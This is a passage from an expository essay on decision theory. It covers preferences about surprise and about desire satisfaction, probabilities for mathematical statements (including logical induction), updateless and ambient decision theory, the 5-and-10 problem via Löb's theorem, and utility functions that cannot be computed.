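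In an equilibrium, Bob would know the probability with which Alice cooperates. If it is above zero, he isn't certain that she will defect, so the table applies. Defecting is then better for her whatever he does, so she has no reason ever to cooperate. If it is zero, he is certain that she will defect. Defecting then gives her −1 and cooperating gives her at least 0, so she would rather cooperate. There is therefore no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because the value to Alice of defecting jumps from −1 to at least 1 as soon as Bob's confidence that she will defect falls below 100 percent.

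Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the idea of equilibrium, which requires players to have accurate expectations even when they want to defy expectations. Rationalizability is a weaker standard. A choice is rationalizable if it is best given the player's beliefs, she believes that the other players also choose what is best given theirs, and so on. Her beliefs may be wrong. Both cooperation and defection are rationalizable in this game. For example, Alice might cooperate because she mistakenly thinks Bob is certain that she will defect.

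Even a rationalizable choice may not exist if a preference refers to infinitely many levels of belief. Suppose Bob wants to propose only if Alice doesn't suspect it, doesn't suspect that he thinks she might suspect it, and so on. If she has no suspicion at any level, she is certain that he won't propose. Since she believes he is rational, she must think he has a reason not to, and the only possible reason is that he thinks she might have some suspicion. But that is a suspicion at a higher level. So she must have some suspicion, and anyone who follows the argument knows it. Bob then shouldn't propose, and if everyone knows that he won't, she has nothing to suspect. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that a rationalizable choice always exists if each player's utility depends on only finitely many statements.

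*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2020), by the same three researchers, explains why the standard theory of games with incomplete information can't express a wish to surprise. In that theory, players have beliefs about facts, such as how strong an opponent is, and about each other's beliefs, which is enough to represent embarrassment. Suppose a student has to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question or pass. Her payoff is −2 for passing and 5 for a correct guess. For a wrong guess, it is −5 if her classmate doesn't know the answer and −15 if he does. If she thinks each answer is equally likely, her expected payoff from guessing is 0 in front of a classmate who doesn't know the answer and −5 in front of one who does, so she guesses in front of the former and passes in front of the latter.

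But the facts in the standard theory don't include what the players will do, so the student's utility can't depend on whether her classmate expects her to pass. Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each player an intended action as well as an actual one. Other players have beliefs about the intended action, and a player who wants to surprise them prefers to take an action they don't think she intends. In equilibrium, each player's intended and actual actions must be the same, and here too some games have no equilibrium.

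### Desires about satisfaction

Wanting to be wanted doesn't usually lead to a contradiction. If a woman wants her friend to want her company, whether he does needn't depend on her own desire. Contradictions arise from desires about whether desires are *satisfied*.

These desires matter most for the theory that we benefit from getting what we want and are worse off when we want something that doesn't happen (Heathwood, 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Someone who accepts this theory and cares about a friend's welfare needs to know how well the friend's desires are satisfied. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow, 2009) discusses a case in which the question of how well someone's desires are satisfied seems to have no answer.

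A man wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather, and mostly doesn't get them. His welfare is the total intensity of his satisfied desires minus the total intensity of his frustrated ones, which comes to −6 for these three. He also wants, with an intensity of 10, to be badly off, meaning to have welfare below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

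The argument against the desire theory has two premises:

1. Someone could have this set of desires.
2. If the desire theory is true, nobody could have it.

If both are true, the desire theory is false. Skow credits Heathwood with a related paradox that doesn't depend on the theory, in which someone wants that very desire not to be satisfied, so the desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't.

One response is to reject the first premise by restricting which desires are possible. On one account, having a desire means being disposed to bring about some possible worlds instead of others. The desire that this very desire be frustrated doesn't correspond to any consistent division of worlds, so nobody can have it, even if a hypnotist has convinced them that they do. A defender of the desire theory can say the same about the desire to be badly off.

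Skow thinks this is much less plausible for the desire to be badly off. A man full of self-loathing in a bar may understand perfectly well what welfare is and want his own to be negative. The restriction would also have strange effects. Suppose his desire to be badly off has an intensity of 10, and his only other desire is for peanuts, with an intensity of 20. While he is eating some, his welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. But his desire for peanuts weakens as he eats, and once its intensity falls below 10, the contradiction returns. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, although he notices no such change. The only way to avoid this result is to say that nobody can ever want to be badly off.

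Restricting desires about one's own welfare would not be enough either. Suppose A's only desire is for B to be well off, and B's only desire is for A to be badly off. If A is well off, A's desire is satisfied, so B is well off. Then B's desire is also satisfied, so A is badly off. If we instead assume that A is badly off, similar reasoning implies that A is well off.

Skow instead rejects the second premise by allowing degrees of satisfaction, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. In the simplest version, welfare W lies between −M and M, and the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. The man's welfare must then obey:

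W = −6 + 10·(−W/M)

The solution is W = −6M/(M + 10). If M is 40, his welfare is −4.8 and his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.12. That adds 1.2 to the −6 from his other desires, which gives −4.8 again. There is a consistent level of welfare as long as the degree of satisfaction falls continuously as welfare rises, even if welfare is unbounded or the relation isn't linear.

The present and the proposal differed in the same way. The woman had a stable mixture because the dependence on her friend's beliefs was smooth, while Bob had nothing stable because the dependence was sharp. Skow accepts that nobody could have a desire that is completely satisfied whenever welfare is below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. He doubts that people can tell by reflection that their desires have such a cut-off. He also has no general theory of degrees of desire satisfaction. A runner who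 wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer seems to have got some of what she wanted, but it is unclear how slow she would have to be for her desire to count as frustrated.

If two people each want only that the other's desire be satisfied, allowing degrees of satisfaction doesn't determine how satisfied their desires are. It only adds solutions, because their desires are like the equations u = v and v = u, which hold for any degree from −1 to 1 that is the same for both. Skow compares a similar case, a person whose only desire is to be well off, to the sentence "This sentence is true", which is ungrounded because nothing outside it settles whether it is true. He thinks there may be no fact about how well off this person is, although anyone trying to maximise total welfare would need a number.

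We could require desires to be grounded, though Skow doesn't propose this. A desire would then count only if we can trace its satisfaction back to facts that aren't about satisfaction, such as whether someone has a beer. This would exclude the desire for its own frustration and the desires of the two people who want only each other's satisfaction. But a strict version would also exclude the desires of a woman and her friend who each enjoy their own dinner and give the other's utility a weight of 0.5, because tracing her utility leads to his and then back to hers. Their desires cause no problem, since their utility equations have exactly one solution. We could instead require only that a set of desires has exactly one solution. Whether the woman's desire for her friend's happiness counts would then depend on how strongly he cares about hers, which she might not know.

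## Preferences about mathematical facts

A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture may want it to be true, even if nobody ever finds out. She may also want someone to prove it, or she may have bet on it and want the payout. Expected utility theory can treat a proof or a payout like any other event, but the conjecture's truth is not an event, and nothing she does can make it true.

### When a fixed fact affects a choice

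Suppose she is choosing between a holiday, which she values at 3, and a year's work on the conjecture, which she values at 1. She also values the conjecture being true at 100, and thinks it is 90 percent likely to be true. The holiday is then worth 3 + 90 = 93 and the work 1 + 90 = 91. If she thought the conjecture 50 percent likely, the totals would be 53 and 51. The conjecture adds the same amount to both options, so she goes on holiday however likely she thinks it is to be true.

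A preference for a proof doesn't cancel out when she compares her options. If a proof is worth 150 to her and a year's work would raise the chance of one by 2 percentage points, that adds 3 to the expected utility of the work, bringing it to 94, compared with 93 for the holiday. A bet on the conjecture is similar, because it can't pay out until someone settles the question.

The truth of the conjecture can also affect her choice if the value of that truth depends on what she does. Suppose she would be proud of a year spent on a true conjecture and ashamed of a year spent on a false one, so that truth adds 5 to the value of the work and falsity subtracts 20. If the conjecture is 90 percent likely to be true, the work gains 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Leaving out the 90 that both options share, the work is then worth 3.5, which is more than the holiday. At 80 percent, the work gains 4 − 4 = 0, so the holiday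 is worth more.

Jeffrey's theory can give a stranger result. Suppose she has a good instinct for conjectures and tends to work on true ones. Her probability for the conjecture might be 95 percent given that she works on it and 90 percent given that she goes on holiday. The desirability of working is then 1 + 95 = 96, and that of the holiday is 3 + 90 = 93, so she would give up her holiday for the sake of a fact that her work can't change. Joyce's rule avoids this because supposing that she works doesn't change how likely she thinks the conjecture is, so the value of its truth cancels out again.

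In a sense, some mathematical facts depend on an agent's choice. The output of a program is a mathematical fact, and if that program makes the agent's decisions, the agent determines the output by deciding.

### Logical omniscience

These calculations gave a probability of 90 percent to a statement that could not have been otherwise. Standard probability theory forbids this because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so the agent must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

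Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if that digit is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly value the ticket at 10 cents, but the theory permits only a value of 1 dollar or nothing. Savage recognised in 1967 that a person risking money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Jeffrey's propositions don't help represent preferences about mathematical facts, because logically equivalent statements count as one proposition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is the same proposition as "I swim or I don't". If it is false, it is the impossible proposition, which has no desirability.

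In response, the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012) proposed that a person has to give a statement probability one only if she *knows* that it is a logical truth. The usual argument for requiring this for every logical truth is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell her bets that are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who hasn't computed the digit can't tell whether she is overpaying for a 10-cent ticket.

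Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, also weakens the demand for consistency, requiring it only within the limited set of sentences and inferences that a person is using. That set might contain the ten statements "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and the fact that exactly one of them is true. The ten probabilities must then add up to one. The long calculation that would identify the true statement lies outside the set.

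Probabilities of this kind are useful for testing whether large numbers are prime. Around 1 in 230 whole numbers with about a hundred digits is prime. In a test devised by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, a prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4. Someone who picks such a number at random and sees it pass ten rounds should give odds of more than 4,500 to 1 that it is prime, even though chance plays no part in whether a given number is prime.

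Hacking's rule permits giving each digit a probability of 10 percent, but also giving 7 a probability of 90 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof does not determine what the probabilities should be before then.

### Worlds that could not exist

Two other proposals start from preferences. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a choice between 100 dollars and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and otherwise contains 200 dollars. If the digit isn't a 1, the box contains 200 dollars in every consistent state of the world, so Savage's theory treats it as a sure 200 dollars and can't represent any doubt about it.

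We could add impossible worlds, in which the digit is a 1, to the list of states. Lipman sees several difficulties with adding every such world at the start. The agent would have to rank a much larger set of acts. Some of the states would be peculiar, such as one in which 200 times 1 isn't 200. Savage's theory also relies on what the agent would prefer after learning that an event had occurred, and some of these events make no sense. Nobody has sensible preferences among three envelopes after learning that the first contains 10 dollars more than the second, the second 10 more than the third, and the third 10 more than the first.

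Lipman therefore begins with consistent states and derives the impossible ones from the agent's choices. He assumes we know how the agent would rank acts after receiving each consistent set of information. If two logically equivalent sets lead to different rankings, the agent hasn't recognised the equivalence, and we add worlds in which one is true and the other isn't. If she takes the 100 dollars instead of the box, she must think it possible that the box is empty, so we add a world where it is.

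Lipman proves that, under mild technical conditions, an agent's preferences maximise expected utility on some enlarged set of worlds exactly when they meet two requirements. First, after she receives any information that matters to her, a utility function must represent her ranking of acts. Second, the relation "is at least as informative to the agent as" must behave consistently, which includes being transitive. Transitivity excludes an ordinary kind of limited reasoner. Suppose a student has time for only one step of deduction. She can deduce I′ from I, and I″ from I′, but she can't get from I to I″ in time. For her, I is at least as informative as I′, and I′ is at least as informative as I″, but I is not at least as informative as I″. Lipman accepts that his framework doesn't cover this student. The framework also doesn't determine a unique set of impossible worlds.

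*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) goes further by treating acts as programs, which are pieces of text. As *Language-based Decisions* (2021) explains, the agent builds these from simple programs using "if ... then ... else", with conditions that are descriptions of events instead of sets of states. "If the digit is a 1, pay nothing, else pay 200" and "pay 200" are different texts, so the agent may rank them differently even if they always pay the same amount. The states and outcomes are then derived as part of the representation, along with the probabilities and utilities.

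Both theories can therefore describe the mathematician's doubts without implying that she has miscalculated. But they take her preferences as given, so they give no guidance on how confident she should be.

### Prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues try to say which probabilities are reasonable. In their theory of logical induction, a reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a new probability each day. We treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces theorems.

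A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Each day, we value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 dollars, and it gains 50 cents on every later purchase, so its total gains grow without limit.

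A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose a theorem establishes that at least one of two sentences is true, although neither has a proof. Ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each cost 5 dollars in total, and together they are worth at least 10 dollars.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that meets this criterion. The criterion resembles the usual argument that a rational person should avoid bets that are certain to lose, but it applies only to series of bets that someone could find in a reasonable time.

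Traders must also respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, traders could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every price from 50 cents up, so no price would be stable. A trader who responds continuously, buying at one price and selling at another, does neither at some price in between. Skow's degrees of satisfaction gave the man in the bar a consistent level of welfare in a similar way.

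If the far digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability close to 10 percent for large n. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying or selling shares in such claims. In the long run, the inductor's probabilities also satisfy the standard laws of probability. If the Goldbach conjecture is false, a counterexample will eventually be found by deduction, and the conjecture's probability will go to 0. If it has a proof, its probability will go to 1. If it is true but can't be proved from the axioms in use, its probability will settle somewhere between 0 and 1, so the inductor will remain unsure however long it runs.

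The theory also defines expectations for quantities that the reasoner hasn't worked out. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is an average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + ... + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)] / n

Let X be one tenth of an unknown digit of π, and suppose the reasoner gives each possible digit a probability of 10 percent. On day 10 the prices are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. Their average is 0.45, which is correct because the average digit is 4.5. A mathematician whose utility stays between 0 and 1 can estimate it the same way, without knowing which mathematical statements are true.

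These guarantees hold only in the limit, or for large n with no useful bound on how large. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so the criterion permits any price today for the 87,653rd digit. It therefore gives the mathematician little help with this year's bet, though it does give her a standard for revising her beliefs over a very long career. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm ultimately impractical. They add that it isn't a method for making decisions, so it doesn't choose which questions to think about.

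### Choosing by what follows logically

Even perfect probabilities for mathematical statements would not explain how anyone could act on a preference about a mathematical fact. In the 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed that an agent should choose its output based on the logical consequences of that output. Suppose a program S makes the agent's decisions and must return some output when it receives input X. If S returns Y, then every program that calls S with input X receives Y, and so does every program that calls, with the same input, a different procedure that always gives the same answers as S.

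The agent has preferences about how a list of programs runs, considered as mathematical objects, whether or not any physical computer runs them. A utility function gives a number to each combination E of their execution histories. For each output Y, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates the probability P_Y(E) that the programs would run in that way if S returned Y. The agent then picks the Y with the highest value of:

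sum over E of P_Y(E)·U(E)

The physical universe can be one of these programs, with S inside it. Dai leaves open how the module should work and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He also describes expected utility as a placeholder for the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

In the game with the twins, suppose both players run the same program. Each gets 5 if it returns "nice" and 1 if it returns "nasty", so on Dai's approach it should return "nice". A causal decision theorist will object, as before, that one twin's choice doesn't cause the other's. Dai would reply that the two choices aren't separate, since one mathematical fact determines both.

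This became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent chooses the best mapping from observations to actions without first discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. In one of Dai's examples, an agent starts with 100 dollars and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the agent can hand over the 100 dollars. If it lands tails, a predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. If the prediction is always right, an agent that pays on heads ends up with either nothing or 10,100 dollars, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses always ends up with 100. So under this theory, the agent should pay even after it has seen heads and knows that paying will gain it nothing. This follows if the agent is choosing what its program returns on heads, because the predictor's calculation depends on that too, but many people find it hard to accept.

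Vladimir Nesov developed the idea in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), another forum post. A constant program has no inputs, so its code alone determines its output, and it seems to leave nothing for anyone to control. Nesov uses Newcomb's problem as an example. A predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. An open box always holds 1,000 dollars. We can write the whole situation as a constant program, world(), which contains the agent's program and a differently written program that predicts the same output. The agent tries to prove statements such as:

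- If agent() = "closed box", then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = "both boxes", then world() = 1,000.

It then takes the action whose statement gives the higher utility. One of the two statements is true only because its condition is false, since logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. But the agent doesn't know which one until it decides. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, Nesov describes the result as updateless decision theory with the intuition module replaced by first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". He calls this influence ambient control, because the agent may affect the world through any fact that follows from its output, wherever that fact matters.

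Such an agent could have preferences about mathematics alone. Dai suggests that it might care about all mathematical structures, in which case it would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions. There is no reason to think that Goldbach's conjecture is one of those parts, so even on this theory its truth almost certainly still cancels out when the mathematician compares options.

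### Five dollars or ten

An agent that acts on proofs about itself can make bad choices. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program and the rules. It searches all proofs up to some very large length for one showing that taking $5 would get it more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

Let P be the statement "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0." The agent will take 5, for the following reasons:

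1. If the agent finds a proof of P, its program makes it take 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's proof system can verify this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes 5.

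*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents this as an example of a spurious counterfactual. Every line of the proof is correct. The agent would have received 10 if it had taken 10, but it never tests the statement that it would have received 0, because it acts on that statement and doesn't take the 10.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines an explanation of Löb's theorem, which is a surprising result. We construct a sentence Ψ that says roughly "If this sentence has a proof, then P". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof, and together these give a proof of P. By assumption, a proof of P makes P true. We have shown that if Ψ has a proof, then P is true, which is what Ψ states. So Ψ has a proof, and P follows. A version of the theorem also covers proof searches of limited length, if the limit is high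 enough.

The same theorem can help agents cooperate when they reason about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies players that can read each other's programs and cooperate only if they can prove certain statements. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses one such player, DupocBot, which runs a limited search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and they do. Neither has to run the other's program, so they avoid the endless calls between the woman's program and her friend's. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because its proof system proves only true statements and so never proves that a defector will cooperate.

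### Reasoning about what the agent won't do

One way to fix the 5-and-10 problem is to have the agent search, before it compares payoffs, for a proof that it won take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a form of diagonalization, which means building something that differs from every prediction of it.

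The rule breaks the argument at step 1. The agent knows that taking 10 gives 10. From a proof of P, it could deduce that taking 10 would give both 0 and 10, which is impossible, and so prove that it won't take 10. The rule would then make it take 10, and P would be false. So a proof of P no longer makes P true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the agent's axioms are sound, it never finds a proof that it won't take some action, so it never has to act on the rule.

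This repair works only if the search for proofs that rule out an action goes further than the search for payoffs. Otherwise, the agent might find P and miss the longer proof that refutes it. If the axioms contain a mistake, the agent will do whatever a faulty proof ruled out, however harmful. The rule also applies only when the agent is certain. An agent that was merely very confident that taking the 10 dollars would be bad would still leave them, and it would never get the evidence that could correct its belief.

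Adding uncertainty about the situation doesn't solve the problem, as *Embedded Agency* points out. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that it faces the choice as described and thinks that otherwise both actions pay 3. If it has the spurious belief that taking 10 pays 0 in the choice as described, it values taking 5 at 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9 and taking 10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, although the true value of taking 10 is 9.65.

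An agent could instead use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate how much money it expects given that it takes 10. This requires dividing by the probability that it takes 10, so the answer becomes unreliable as that probability approaches zero and is undefined at zero, a defect that Jeffrey's theory shares. The agent could keep the probability above zero by occasionally acting at random. But random acts cost money and may have different consequences from deliberate ones, especially if other agents can predict which acts are random.

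In reply to Nesov, a reader suggested a simpler method, which is to replace the agent's program in world() with each possible action and compare the results. This gives the right answer in the 5-and-10 problem. In Newcomb's problem, it replaces the agent's program but not the predictor's, which has different code. The contents of the closed box then seem fixed, and taking both boxes always looks better by 1,000 dollars. To get Nesov's answer, the agent must already know which other programs depend on its own, which the proofs were meant to establish.

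Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions about agents: they believe every theorem, they believe that they have the beliefs they have, and if they believe an implication and its condition, they also believe its conclusion. Most formal models of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If agents can form sentences like Ψ, the system can then prove, for any statement, that the statement is true if it is known. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Models of belief fail in the same way if they assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this contradiction. They could stop an agent from reasoning its way into believing P, but they don't supply the missing judgement of what would have happened if it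 had taken 10.

That judgement concerns something logically impossible, since a program that returns 5 could not have returned 10 without being a different program. *Embedded Agency* calls such judgements counterlogicals. Lipman's treatment of impossible worlds does not cover them, because he considers only preferences given consistent information, and "this program returns 10" is inconsistent with the program's code. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory of counterlogicals must select the relevant consequences, and no proposal so far does this in general. The lack of such a theory does not affect the mathematician, because no plausible one would make Goldbach's conjecture depend on whether she goes on holiday. An agent like Dai's, with preferences about all of mathematics, would need one to know which parts it could improve.

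## Utility functions that cannot be computed

Some preferences concern everything that will ever happen. For example, a person might want his brother to keep a promise eventually, however long he takes, or want a species never to die out. No record of the past, however long, can show that the brother will never keep his promise or that the species will never die out. Preferences like these can give every history a definite utility that no program can calculate.

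### What a program can read

A history never ends, so a program has to read it step by step. A utility function on histories is computable if some program can read any history this way and always halt with the history's utility to within any chosen margin of error. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses an equivalent definition for the goals of artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

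Let the margin be 0.1, and suppose the program reads 50 steps of some history before it halts. If another history has the same first 50 steps, the program gives the same answer for it. That answer is within 0.1 of both histories' utilities, so the two utilities differ by at most 0.2. A smaller margin may require more steps, but the number is always finite. So if utility is computable, events late enough in a history can change its utility only slightly. Mathematicians call such a function continuous.

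The number of steps the program reads may vary from one history to another. But if each step has only finitely many possibilities, there is a single number of steps, called a horizon, that is enough for every history. Suppose there were no horizon. Then, for any number of steps, the program would read further than that on some history. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, at least one begins histories on which the program reads arbitrarily far. After that step, at least one second step has the same property, and so on. Following these steps gives a history on which the program never stops reading, which contradicts the assumption that it always halts. Yang and colleagues add that a program can calculate the horizon for any margin.

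Utility is therefore bounded. If each step has two possibilities and the horizon for a margin of 0.1 is 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ possible openings, so the program has at most 2⁵⁰ different answers, and every utility lies within 0.1 of one of them. So no program can compute the utility of a person who wants extra years of life without limit, if each step of her history records only whether she is alive that year. The genie's offer is different because she can name any whole number in a single step, which gives that step infinitely many possibilities. Her utility for the number she names is computable but unbounded.

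A best history must also exist. Let S be the lowest number that no utility exceeds, so that some histories have utilities as close to S as we like. At least one first step must begin histories with utilities arbitrarily close to S. We choose such a step, then choose a second step in the same way, and continue. For any n, the resulting history shares its first n steps with histories whose utilities are arbitrarily close to S. By continuity, its own utility is S.

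### The button

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* tests the requirement that utility functions be computable with a version of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent may press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. On any day, the agent loses nothing by waiting until the next, but if it always waits, it gets −10.

We can write a history as a string of 0s, with a 1 on the day the agent presses. A program that calculated the utility to within 1 would have to halt on an endless string of 0s with an answer near −10. If it halted after reading, say, 500 zeros, it would give the same answer for a history with a press on day 501, which is worth 10. So the utility function is not computable, even though it is bounded and has many best histories.

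A program can start with an estimate of −10 for the utility and raise it to 10 if it reads a 1. The estimate is never too high and is eventually right, but while it stays at −10, nobody can tell whether it is final. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

Demski notes that a defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude the button, because that removes the paradox. But the same rule excludes the wishes about the promise and the species, which don't seem irrational.

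### When a later day is always better

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a variant in which no plan is best. Pressing for the first time on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing is worth 0. As with naming a number to the genie, the next day is always better. Choosing a day at random doesn't help, since delaying the whole plan by a day improves it. An agent that compares pressing today with pressing tomorrow will wait every time and end up with 0.

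The function is discontinuous only at the history in which the agent never presses. Histories with a very late press are identical to that history for a long time and are worth nearly 1, but never pressing is worth 0. If never pressing were worth 1 instead, the function would be continuous, and even computable, but the best history would be the one in which the agent never presses. Continuity guarantees a best history by requiring the value of never pressing to equal the limit of the values of later and later presses.

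The agent could also settle for a plan that is nearly best. If it presses on day 100, it gets 0.99 and gives up less than 0.01. But its utility function doesn't determine how much it should be willing to give up.

### What discounting changes

The usual way to obtain a continuous utility function is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on. If no reward is larger than 1, the discounted rewards after the first 44 add up to at most 0.9⁴⁴/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.097. A program can therefore add up the first 44 and stop, with an error below 0.1. This works only if rewards grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them. If rewards double at every step, their discounted values still grow by a factor of 1.8 each step.

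Discounting gives the variant a best day. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ(1 − 1/n), which is 0.486 on day 3, 0.492 on day 4 and 0.472 on day 5, so the agent should press on day 4. With a factor of 0.999, it should press on day 32. The best day therefore depends on the factor, which we introduced only so that a best day would exist.

For the original button, we could value a press on day n at −10 + 20·0.9ⁿ and leave never pressing at −10. A press is then worth 8 on day 1, about −3 on day 10 and −9.8 on day 44. The original agent cared only whether it ever pressed the button, but this one treats a very late press as almost as bad as none. Other continuous functions have the same effect, so under any of them, someone who wants a species never to die out must regard extinction far enough in the future as almost as good as survival.

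In return, continuous utility is easier to act on in an unfamiliar environment. Suppose a gate has two levers. Each pull of one lever has a tiny chance of opening the gate for good, and each pull of the other has the same chance of locking it for good. An agent that cares only whether the gate ever opens has to find out which lever is which. The smaller the chance, the more trials this takes, so no fixed number of trials is enough in every case. With discounting, the choice of lever matters less as the chance shrinks, because the gate will probably open or lock too late to affect utility much.

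Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can, with high probability, learn a nearly optimal way of acting for any computable goal after a limited amount of sampling and computation. The limit depends on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on unknown probabilities like those of the levers. The proof calculates a time horizon and ignores everything after it. Some uncomputable goals can also be learned this way, but the same researchers had earlier shown that some goals about an entire infinite history cannot.

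### Expectations without whole histories

Demski argues that a utility function need not be computable, because an agent never has to evaluate a whole history. It needs only expected utilities for its available options and a way to update them. An uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility is defined as a function on worlds. Jeffrey's theory starts instead from expectations about propositions, so there is less reason to assume that a function on worlds matching those expectations would be computable.

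For example, the agent with the original button might begin with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and its expected utility falls to −3.3. If day 2 also passes without a press, these figures fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate them with simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility function itself. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses immediately. Demski uses this kind of example to illustrate consistent updating, not to solve the paradox.

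Kosoy's review gives a different set of beliefs, for which the method fails. Someone chooses a program at random by tossing a coin for each of its bits, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press during the first n days by running at most 2ⁿ cases, because the program can read at most n coin tosses in n steps. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant Ω, is not computable.

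To see why, suppose we could calculate Ω as precisely as we liked and wanted to know whether a certain 20-bit program halts. The coin tosses produce that program with probability 2⁻²⁰. We find a number q that is below Ω by less than 2⁻²⁰. Then we run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total passes q. If our program has not halted by then, it never will, because adding its 2⁻²⁰ would take the total above Ω. We could do the same for a program of any length, which contradicts Turing's result.

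The expected utility of leaving the button to the machine is 20Ω − 10, so it isn't computable either. Waiting doesn't make it computable, since anyone who could calculate the probability of a press after 1,000 days without one could use it to calculate Ω. With Demski's numbers, the agent can compute the expected utility because it can calculate how much probability remains for a press after any given day, which nobody can do in Kosoy's example.

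This can affect a choice. If the agent can swap the machine for a certain payoff of 5, it should keep the machine only if Ω is above 0.75. Running more programs gives better lower bounds on Ω, which will eventually show that Ω is above 0.75 if it is, but can never show that it is below. Kosoy asks how often an agent with an uncomputable utility function can still compute all the expectations it needs. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case first.

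Updating can be uncomputable for another reason. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct two random numbers between 0 and 1 that a program can generate together to any precision. But no program can calculate the probability distribution of the first given the exact value of the second, because that distribution encodes which programs halt. This result is less of a problem for Demski, because conditioning is computable for discrete evidence, such as whether the agent has pressed the button so far. It is also computable for measurements with a suitable kind of random error.

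### Why an agent might wait forever

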